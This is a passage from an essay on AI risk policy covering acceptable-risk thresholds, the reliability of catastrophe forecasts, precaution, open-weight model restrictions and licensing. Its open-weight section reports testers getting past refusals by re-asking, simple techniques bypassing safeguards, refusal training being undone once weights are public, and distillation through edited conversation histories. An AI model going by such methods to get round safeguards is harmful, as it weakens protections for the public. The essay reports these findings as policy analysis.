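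In Jones's spending model, the best annual budget is 16.9% of GDP if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is twenty years away. More risk remains in the five-year case (0.78%, compared with 0.62%) despite the higher annual spending, because the work has less time to accumulate.

Waiting has value if it brings information. Suppose again that the risk is 20%, but that a test due in two years will show whether it is 40% or zero, with even odds of each. Pausing now yields a net benefit of 4% of L. Waiting for the test and pausing only if the risk proves to be 40% yields 5%, because half the time this avoids an unnecessary pause. But the 5% figure assumes that nothing goes wrong before the test. If more than a sixth of the danger falls within those two years, pausing now is better.

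The information also has to be good enough to change the decision. The participants in the 2023 collaboration expected even their best questions to narrow the gap between them only a little. If they were right, neither side would have gained much by waiting for the answers.

People who want to slow AI and people who want to speed it up can both appeal to the value of learning. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that society may do best to delay a transformative technology if its harm is irreversible. Gan contrasts this with a result by Joshua Gans that generally favours faster adoption, because people learn about the risks by using the technology. The disagreement is partly about how AI's dangers can be discovered. Delay gives researchers time to find dangers that show up in a laboratory, but it mostly postpones learning about those that show up only in widespread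 use. That is a weak argument for faster adoption if those dangers could be fatal.

### How values move the threshold

Nobody can simply measure C and L, and people who agree about p can still weigh them differently. Someone who prizes liberty will give heavy weight to the freedom developers lose under a licensing law, even if the law costs little money. Someone who distrusts the state will add the chance that officials abuse the new powers. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will count the deaths in every year of delay.

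L depends on whose losses count. If it includes everyone who might ever live, almost any sacrifice today can look worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that democratic governments can't use this reasoning, because it would have them reduce existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They also think governments don't need it, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

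*The A.I. Dilemma*, an earlier paper (Jones, 2023), shows how far such choices can move the threshold. It models a technology that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries some risk of killing everyone. The result depends mostly on how quickly extra income loses its value to people, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a fixed upper limit.

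In the simplest version, society chooses how many years to run the AI, with a 1% risk of extinction in each year. It should stop once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With 10% growth, that ratio is 10, and a year of life in the United States is now worth about six years' consumption. With log utility, the value of life rises slowly, so society should continue for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the value of life rises faster, and society should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio drops to 5, below the current value of six, so society shouldn't start at all, even with log utility.

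A second version has a one-time risk at the outset instead of an annual one, and its result is the highest risk worth accepting. That risk is the threshold probability p* for one measure, giving up the technology entirely. This measure removes all of the risk, so r is 1, and C is everything the technology would have brought.

| γ | 10% growth | Immediate infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved |
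|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even infinite riches justify only slightly more risk than fast growth does, because people already have close to the most benefit that wealth can give them. Longer lives don't lose value in this way, because they are the same kind of good that extinction takes away. Someone who accepts Hinton's range of 10% to 20% and sets γ at 2 should refuse the technology if it only makes people richer, but take it if it also halves the death rate. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey is almost exactly the highest risk that greater wealth alone would justify.

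Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones discounted future welfare less, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future welfare lost to extinction counted for more. But when AI also halved the death rate, the same change in discounting raised the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

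Evidence about how people behave doesn't settle which row of the table to use. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ran a similar analysis with values from 0.7 to 2, a range they think comfortably covers the reasonable estimates in the literature. Moving from about 1 to 2 in the table above lowers the threshold from 35% to 4.9%. Growiec and Prettner also called using this kind of utility function for existential risk "uncharted territory". Economists usually estimate such functions from ordinary decisions about saving, work and insurance, so extending them to human extinction takes some faith.

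The model has only two options, using AI or not using it, while most real proposals lie somewhere in between. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until safety work has brought the risk down. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the first is much worse, and for them the thresholds should be lower. I would not read these percentages as advice, but they show that two people with the same p can be on opposite sides of a threshold because they value money and longer lives differently.

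### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

All of this assumes that p is a meaningful number. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can justify a figure for existential risk well enough for governments to rely on it. They consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic. The first is to use past events, as insurers do to estimate the chance of a car crash, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with records of small impacts to estimate the risk from large asteroids, but no theory of comparable strength covers AI and the institutions around it. That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as guesswork presented in numbers.

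In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the forecasting specialists put it at 1% or less.

A good track record doesn't help much here either, because a forecaster could exaggerate the risk of rare disasters for a whole career without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million chance ten-thousandfold. A judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling which is better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

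*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts because they let people check who has predicted AI progress well. That is a fair defence of forecasts about AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think have a place in policy. But it doesn't show that someone who predicts benchmark scores well can also estimate the chance of extinction.

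I find the case against precision convincing. Its implications for policy are less clear, because a policymaker using the threshold formula needs to know only whether the risk is above or below p*. The reporting duty in the example passes the test at any risk above 0.02%, so it makes no difference to that decision whether the true figure is 1% or 10%. The long pause has a threshold of 6.7%, which falls within the range the AI experts gave, so the unreliability of the estimates matters for that decision.

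Uncertainty about p also can't by itself favour leaving AI alone. One reader of the essay asked how it could call the forecasts unreliable and yet confidently claim that restrictions would increase the risk. The second claim is about r, and nobody has a record of past cases for r either. Another reader pointed out that judging a policy requires an estimate of what would happen without it, and that for AI this baseline is hard even to define. Companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product, so nobody expects a world with AI and no safety work.

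Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that doesn't depend on forecasting. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their risk estimates. Someone can accept this as a principle of government, but it is a view about who bears the burden of proof, and someone who thinks a company has no right to risk other people's lives will put that burden on the company.

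In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) is more sympathetic to the essay than most people who share her level of concern about AI. She compares science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence because looser rules would invite abuse. She expects that governments freer to act on speculative arguments would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

Strict rules cause delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. Cotra thinks a similar delay with AI has "a serious chance of getting us killed". As an example of how quickly evidence goes out of date, she cites a trial by the evaluation group METR, which found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design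 no longer worked because participants dropped out or changed their tasks rather than risk having to work without AI.

She proposes speeding up the science. She thinks researchers could still agree on enough to support serious technical standards before it is too late, partly because there is now so much real behaviour to study. She doesn't say how likely this is, and a reader asked for odds. If researchers don't agree in time, governments will need a rule for choosing between acting on weak evidence and acting too late.

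### Precaution and robustness

Some people reject the formula because it averages over outcomes using odds that nobody can defend. They prefer a rule that doesn't need p when there is deep uncertainty, meaning that people can't agree on the probabilities or even on which outcomes are possible. One such rule is minimax, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. Another is minimax regret, which looks at how far each option could fall short of the best choice and picks the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

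The two rules give different answers about the long pause when applied to three views of the world. The entries are expected losses as a percentage of L, including the loss from the pause itself.

| If this is true | No pause | Pause | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is 0.12%, pause removes 30% of it | 0.12 | 2.08 | 1.96 for pausing |
| Risk is 20%, pause removes 30% of it | 20 | 16 | 4 for not pausing |
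| Risk is 20%, pause raises it by 5% | 20 | 23 | 3 for pausing |

Minimax favours no pause, because its worst case is 20, compared with 23 for the pause. Minimax regret favours the pause, because its largest regret is 3, compared with 4 for no pause. Neither rule uses the probabilities of the rows, but both depend heavily on which rows are in the table. Without the third row, both would favour the pause. If the pause raised the risk by 15% instead of 5% in the third row, both would favour no pause. So people who use these rules to avoid arguing about probabilities end up arguing about which possibilities to include in the table.

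The philosopher Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, explained that minimax is so pessimistic because it amounts to assuming that nature is an intelligent opponent who has picked the odds most harmful to you. He thought this was a poor general policy, but accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right and said that an account of when was missing. Human extinction seems a natural candidate for such caution, but minimax doesn't help someone who fears extinction both with the pause and without it.

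The precautionary principle, as usually stated, is that a lack of proof is no reason to put off protection against serious harm. This works well when the protective measure is plainly safe. But when each side believes that the other's policy could end in disaster, both can cite the principle in support of their own policy, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

Precaution can still change where the argument starts. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, discusses a proposal by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. A decision-maker would assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what might prevent it, whereas the usual approach is to assume that humanity survives and ask what might go wrong. People then have to name what they are relying on, such as a technical limit, a ban or a successful method of control. But the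 assumption of doom needs a defence as much as the assumption of survival does, and the participants in the 2023 collaboration had already failed to agree on which of the two was the extraordinary claim.

A robust policy does reasonably well across the whole range of views. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit many estimates of the risk and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Suiting many estimates is a sensible aim, but the second condition is stricter than it looks, because it rules out any measure whose only benefit is to prevent a catastrophe, however small its burden. The same condition would rule out fire insurance, which isn't worth buying if the risk of fire is negligible. One of the essay's readers suggested the missing condition, that the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

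In their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience, meaning institutions' capacity to respond to unforeseen effects. They argue that harm comes when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so society will have many chances to step in. If so, governments can do a lot without settling p. But resilience helps only if someone is still able to respond after the first serious failure, and Yampolskiy denies that anyone would be. A person's choice of a robust policy can therefore still depend on what kind of catastrophe they expect.

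### Facts, values and the standard of evidence

The formula separates facts (p and r) from values (the weights given to L and C). In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) argued that nobody can separate them so neatly. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how probable the Manhattan Project scientists had required it to be that the first atomic test wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

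One reply is that scientists should report the probability and let others decide what to do. Jeffrey developed it with the example of a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor treating children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet treating monkeys does, so a scientist who declares it "safe" will have used the wrong standard for one of them. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each can apply their own standard. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is, which again requires judging that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted that his picture of science had serious, perhaps fatal, difficulties.

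Later writers moved the argument from science in general to advice for governments. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to find fault with Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for advisers, who have to put what they know into a form that policymakers can use. Defenders of value-free advice answer that advisers can hedge by giving ranges or saying that they don't know. These defenders point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has rules for reporting uncertainty. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel's authors still have to translate their findings into the prescribed terms. I think careful wording removes much of the problem. It can't remove all of it, because a minister with a deadline will ask for something shorter than a full account of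 the uncertainty.

AI risk has clear examples of what Rudner described. Narayanan and Kapoor chose to examine why forecasters might overestimate the danger, and not why they might underestimate it, because, they said, people were using high estimates to justify restrictions on freedom. This is a standard of evidence chosen for its consequences. They also noticed an incentive that pushes estimates up. Under the scoring rule Metaculus uses, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so anyone unsure of a small probability has a reason to report the high end of their range. In both cases, the consequences of a mistake affect the estimate before any policymaker sees it.

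Suppose a company must decide whether a new model has reached a dangerous level of skill in designing viruses, and the tests are ambiguous. One evaluator says it has, for fear of releasing a weapon, while another says it hasn't, for fear of needlessly holding back a useful medical tool. They could agree on every test result and on the probability that the model is dangerous, but a reader who saw only their verdicts would take this for a scientific dispute. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make, and the National Research Council's committee asked much the same of US agencies in 1983. In this case, the evaluators would have to publish both their estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous and the probability at which they would have changed their answer.

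## Restrictions on open-weight models

A company that keeps a model's weights private runs the model on its own servers and lets people use it over the internet. It can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights gives up these powers permanently, because anyone may have made a copy. People disagree about how dangerous that loss is and about whether restricting publication would reduce the danger much.

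### What publishing the weights changes

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open and closed models on hacking tasks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring and user bans work only while the developer controls access. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

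Some recent open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them. AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, by asking again. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers published these results for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 was similar.

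Open models also have benefits that closed models can't match. People can run them privately, adapt them to their own work, and count on them not changing or disappearing. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs access to the weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, as saying that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Open models are also cheap, which helps both small companies and criminals. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

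### From monitoring to prohibition

The mildest measure is monitoring. Government testers evaluate models, track how far open models trail closed ones, and warn the people who defend computer networks, but they don't stop anyone from publishing models.

Under staged release, a developer first offers a model through its own servers or to selected users, and publishes the weights later if no serious problem appears. Anthropic tried the restricted first stage with a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models, according to Fasano and colleagues. A stricter form would give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users for approved purposes, a possibility raised in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

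Capability thresholds make the publication of a model's weights depend on test results. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness and would use a rigorous risk assessment to determine how openly a developer may release a model. It found that developers and governments have no shared standard for making this decision. If an authority has to approve each release, the threshold becomes a form of licensing.

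The most severe measure is a ban, which can forbid developers to publish weights or forbid people to use weights that someone else has published. The American debate in July 2026 was largely about bans on use, because some officials were reportedly considering barring US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

### The case for restriction

AISI says that releasing an open model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer can withhold the weights now and publish them later, but can't take them back once they are published.

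Evidence that open-weight models can help hackers has become fairly concrete. The research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*). Firefox's developers had published these fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. Anyone who studies a fix can learn what was wrong with the old version, so people still running that version are exposed until they get the update.

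The problem may be worse in biology. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. Defence would take years, even at the speed of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders equal access to a model would strongly favour attackers.

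Supporters of restriction also answer the objection that criminals would ignore a ban. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that people usually need a hosting platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company to run them, and that US law can reach both. It compares the ban to gun laws, which improve public safety without disarming every criminal. The comparison works better for amateurs than for foreign intelligence services, which can run their own copies on their own computers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly concludes that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

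### The case against restriction

The main industry statement against restricting open-weight models is Nvidia's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, had prompted the debate. Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face were among the first to sign, and *Responsibility follows control* later counted more than 230 signatories.

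The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers can't control them after release, but they oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that outside researchers can find flaws in open models that a closed company might miss or hide. If a handful of companies control all the advanced models, in the signatories' view, each becomes a single point of failure and has a great deal of power over its customers. The signatories also warn that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas.

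Opponents of restrictions support their argument about outside scrutiny by comparing open models to open-source software. But researchers can't read a model's weights the way programmers read source code to find and repair a flaw, and nobody can force a repair on every copy that people have already downloaded. Scrutiny of open models is still useful, but mostly for improving the next model or preparing defences against the current one.

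Both sides have money at stake. Closed-model companies would benefit from greater scrutiny of their open competitors, and David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of "regulatory capture", in which safety rules protect the largest firms. On the other side, Nvidia sells chips that many people use to run open models. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. It compares such a ban to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices.

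### Marginal risk

Opponents of restriction often argue that governments should look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. An open model that explains how to make a poison adds little risk if the same explanation is in a textbook. In 2024 Kapoor and several colleagues proposed assessing marginal risk by specifying the threat, establishing how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and then looking for evidence of what open models add.

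How much GLM-5.3 helps a hacker depends on what else the hacker could use. It adds a good deal for an amateur who would otherwise have only a search engine, less for a hacker who has found a way around a closed model's safeguards, and almost nothing for one who can download an equally good open model from another company.

A standard based only on marginal risk can also miss risk that builds up gradually. Suppose ten open models come out one after another, each adding 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. A regulator who ignores any increase below 0.2 points would allow all ten, and the total risk would rise by one point. Marginal risk is the right figure for deciding whether to block a particular release, but someone also has to track the total.

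### Resilience and non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more general argument against restriction in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They contrast non-proliferation, which means limiting powerful AI to a few actors, with resilience, which means strengthening society's defences.

Critics of restricting open-weight models doubt that non-proliferation can last. As knowledge of how to build models spreads and the cost of reaching a given capability falls, governments would need ever more intrusive controls to keep the number of developers small. If those controls failed, a society that had relied on them would be badly prepared. Having few developers would also make society more fragile, since many organisations would depend on the same few models and be exposed to the same flaws.

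Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the best place to stop misuse is usually outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesperson from a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the fraud whoever wrote the text. This fits the view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to AI systems. They are also optimistic about preventing loss of control, and write that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

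In cybersecurity, governments have moved some way towards this position. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets this advice as a sign that the agencies no longer thought they could keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious users. The Firefox attacks suggest that one practical defence is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

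But resilience takes time to build, and restricting access can provide some of that time. The defenders who used Mythos Preview had a head start because Anthropic had not released the model to the public. A few months might be enough to repair many software flaws, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine. The case for relying on resilience alone is therefore much stronger for hacking than for engineered pandemics, unless governments prepare for pandemics well in advance.

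Just over half of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey expected dozens of states and groups to have frontier AI by 2035. If they are right, non-proliferation will also become very hard.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

By one measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a public closed model first matched each open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and the measure excludes any stronger models that companies haven't released.

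In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In July AISI had put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so these results don't show that the lag grew again over the summer. The choice of test can change the estimate a great deal. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was about four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have tuned their open models to do well on the public tests.

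Supporters of restriction can describe a short lag as time for defenders to prepare, while opponents can describe it as the time before a restriction becomes pointless. The effect of a restriction depends heavily on what happens during the lag.

Suppose an American developer is about to publish a model that would add 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe over the next year, with the added risk spread evenly across the months. The government forbids publication, but a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model three months later. The last column gives r, the share of the added risk that the restriction removes.

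| What happens during the three months | Added risk removed | r |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders make no difference | 0.2 points | 25% |
| Defenders prepare and halve the danger in the remaining nine months | 0.5 points | 63% |
| Defenders fall behind without the model, and the later danger rises by half | −0.1 points | −13% |

The model's marginal risk and the lag are the same in every row. AISI's emphasis on preparation time supports something like the second row, and the open letter's claim that defenders need access supports something like the third.

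If the foreign model were already available, the American one would add almost no risk. This is close to the actual situation, since the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the best American one in December. An attacker who wants the strongest open model would lose nothing if the US government stopped American companies from publishing theirs. A restriction that also applied in China would have much more effect, and Anthropic likewise argues that safety testing must be global to be effective.

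The argument wouldn't end if open models lagged further behind closed ones, either. Supporters of restriction could say there was still time to act, and opponents could say open models were too far behind to be the main danger.

### Which disagreements are about the risk

The arguments about open weights involve several separate questions, and only some of them concern the size of the risk:

| Question | What the answer affects |
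|---|---|
| How much harm could a malicious user do with the model? | Size of the risk |
| How much of that harm could they do without it? | Marginal risk |
| Does wide access help defenders more than attackers? | Size of the risk and r |
| Can governments stop people from getting or running the weights? | r |
| Will someone abroad publish comparable weights? | r, or marginal risk if they already have |
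| What would research, competition and customers lose? | Cost of the restriction |

Tests such as AISI's help mostly with the first two questions. They can show that a model is good at hacking, but not whether a US ban would keep it from hackers. The third question is harder to classify because it concerns both what happens after publication and what defenders would lose if models were restricted.

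Concentration of power affects more than one row. Someone who dislikes monopoly will count it as a disadvantage of restriction. Someone who thinks a few closed models would be dangerous single points of failure will also give r a lower value. A supporter of open weights wrote in *Responsibility follows control* that the disagreement is mainly about when the risks of open weights justify a restriction and whether a restriction would improve safety, rather than whether the risks exist.

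Amodei is very worried about AI but still opposes a ban on open-weight models. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. He argues that open weights hardly matter to that danger, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. His second fear is misuse and misalignment, and he accepts that open models may be more dangerous in this respect. But a ban on their use by American businesses would not stop criminals, so r in the formula would be close to zero.

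Amodei prefers export controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two could lengthen the lag without restricting publication. The tests could restrict it, since they would achieve little if developers could publish models that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned about powerful open models but signed the industry letter, which Anthropic did not sign.

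Some people who are less worried about catastrophe accept milder measures. Narayanan and Kapoor reject non-proliferation, but they plan to turn their project for measuring AI agents into an early warning system for important capability thresholds. In July 2026 Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Greer's complaint would justify action against the companies even if their models posed no risk of catastrophe.

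### Official positions since 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models in July 2024. The agency assessed the risk these models add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed thresholds, and be ready to act, including by limiting access to weights.

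The Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but exempted published weights. The Commerce Department began to rescind the rule that May, as *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the decision to publish weights with developers and asked the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It also called for evaluations of the national security risks of frontier systems.

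Kimi K3 strained this policy a year later. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought Washington seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. Beijing was reportedly considering its own export restrictions, which could cover open-weight models. If it adopted them, the argument that foreign developers will always publish comparable weights would become much weaker.

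Washington had not added Chinese open-weight companies to the list over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). The American response was instead a mix of bans on government procurement, technical barriers to distillation and support for domestic competitors. To make distillation harder, for instance, Anthropic stopped users from editing their conversation history in ways that could help them extract a model's reasoning.

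Several proposals from the autumn aim to replace Chinese open models with American ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. A safer American model would help users who choose it but would not stop an attacker from choosing a less safe one. Licensing weights in the United States may also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into a licensing system either way.

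## Licensing and approval before release

Licensing would apply to both open and closed models and would resemble the approval an aircraft maker needs before selling a new airliner. The United States has no such law for AI, but in June 2026 its government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back, so people debating licensing now have a real case to argue about.

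### How a regime would work

The law must first define which models it covers. Computing power is a convenient trigger because developers can count it before they know what a model can do. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes covering companies whose models take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A trigger based on measured capability would track the danger more closely, but a model would have to be tested before anyone knew whether the law applied to it.

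The next step is testing, which in Anthropic's plan covers biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The developer runs its own tests and publishes a risk report. An independent evaluator then sees the unredacted report, gets access to the developer's most capable models, and publishes a separate judgement of the risk.

A government agency reviews both documents. If they show a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, or if the evaluator lacked independence, time or access, the agency can seek fines or bar the company from deploying further covered models until it fixes the problem. In extreme cases it can restrict models already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to go to court first, with temporary orders for emergencies.

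Anthropic's plan falls slightly short of licensing in the strict sense. Licensing keeps a model off the market until the authority approves it, whereas Anthropic's plan lets a company that has met its testing and reporting duties release a model unless the authority objects. The difference matters most when the authority is slow or short of staff, because licensing then holds back safe models, while a system of objections lets dangerous ones through.

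*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares licensing with registration, disclosure and auditing. Registration informs an authority that a model exists. Disclosure requires a developer to publish information such as test results, and auditing has outsiders check what the developer has done. None of these three lets anyone stop a release unless the law adds that power. AI companies disagree about whether anyone should have it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed an evaluator that could not block deployment, and eight days later Anthropic proposed a regime in which the government could.

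### The case for approval

An early version of the case for licensing appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that capabilities spread quickly. *Frontier Alignment Is Being Converted Into Compliance Infrastructure*, by aidatumpoint, lists the three building blocks of their plan as standard-setting, registration and reporting, and compliance mechanisms. Licensing was one option for the third. The rationale for it is that a penalty after release comes too late if the harm could be large and irreversible.

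OpenAI itself called for licensing of powerful models that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Support for the idea then declined. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. In 2025, California and New York passed much lighter laws, based mainly on disclosure.

In June 2026, Amodei revived the stronger version in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted a system like the US Federal Aviation Administration's, with mandatory outside testing and government power to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He limited this power to the same four risks as Anthropic's framework and asked for protections against political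 favouritism.

### What changed Amodei's preferred remedy

Until then Amodei had supported little more than transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on jobs. His explanation of the change is a rare chance to see how one person's estimate of the risk relates to the policy he prefers.

He writes that Anthropic already saw in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day produce biological weapons able to threaten millions of people, or act on its own in ways that could threaten humanity. But he had no clear idea what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written too early could impose pointless requirements and miss the worst risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where requirements that matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. A law is also harder to rewrite than a company's own policy. He therefore had mixed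 feelings about SB 1047.

The new evidence he cites is Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills showed that a frontier model could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He does not give a new probability of catastrophe. In the threshold formula, the evidence mainly raised r, the share of the risk that a law could remove. Suppose, using invented figures, that a testing law costs 1% of L and the risk stays at 20%. A law aimed at the wrong dangers might remove only 2% of that risk. This would prevent a loss of 0.4% of L, less than the law costs. A law aimed at dangers that testers can measure might remove 10% of the risk and prevent a loss of 2% of L. Someone using these figures should oppose the first law and support the second without becoming more worried.

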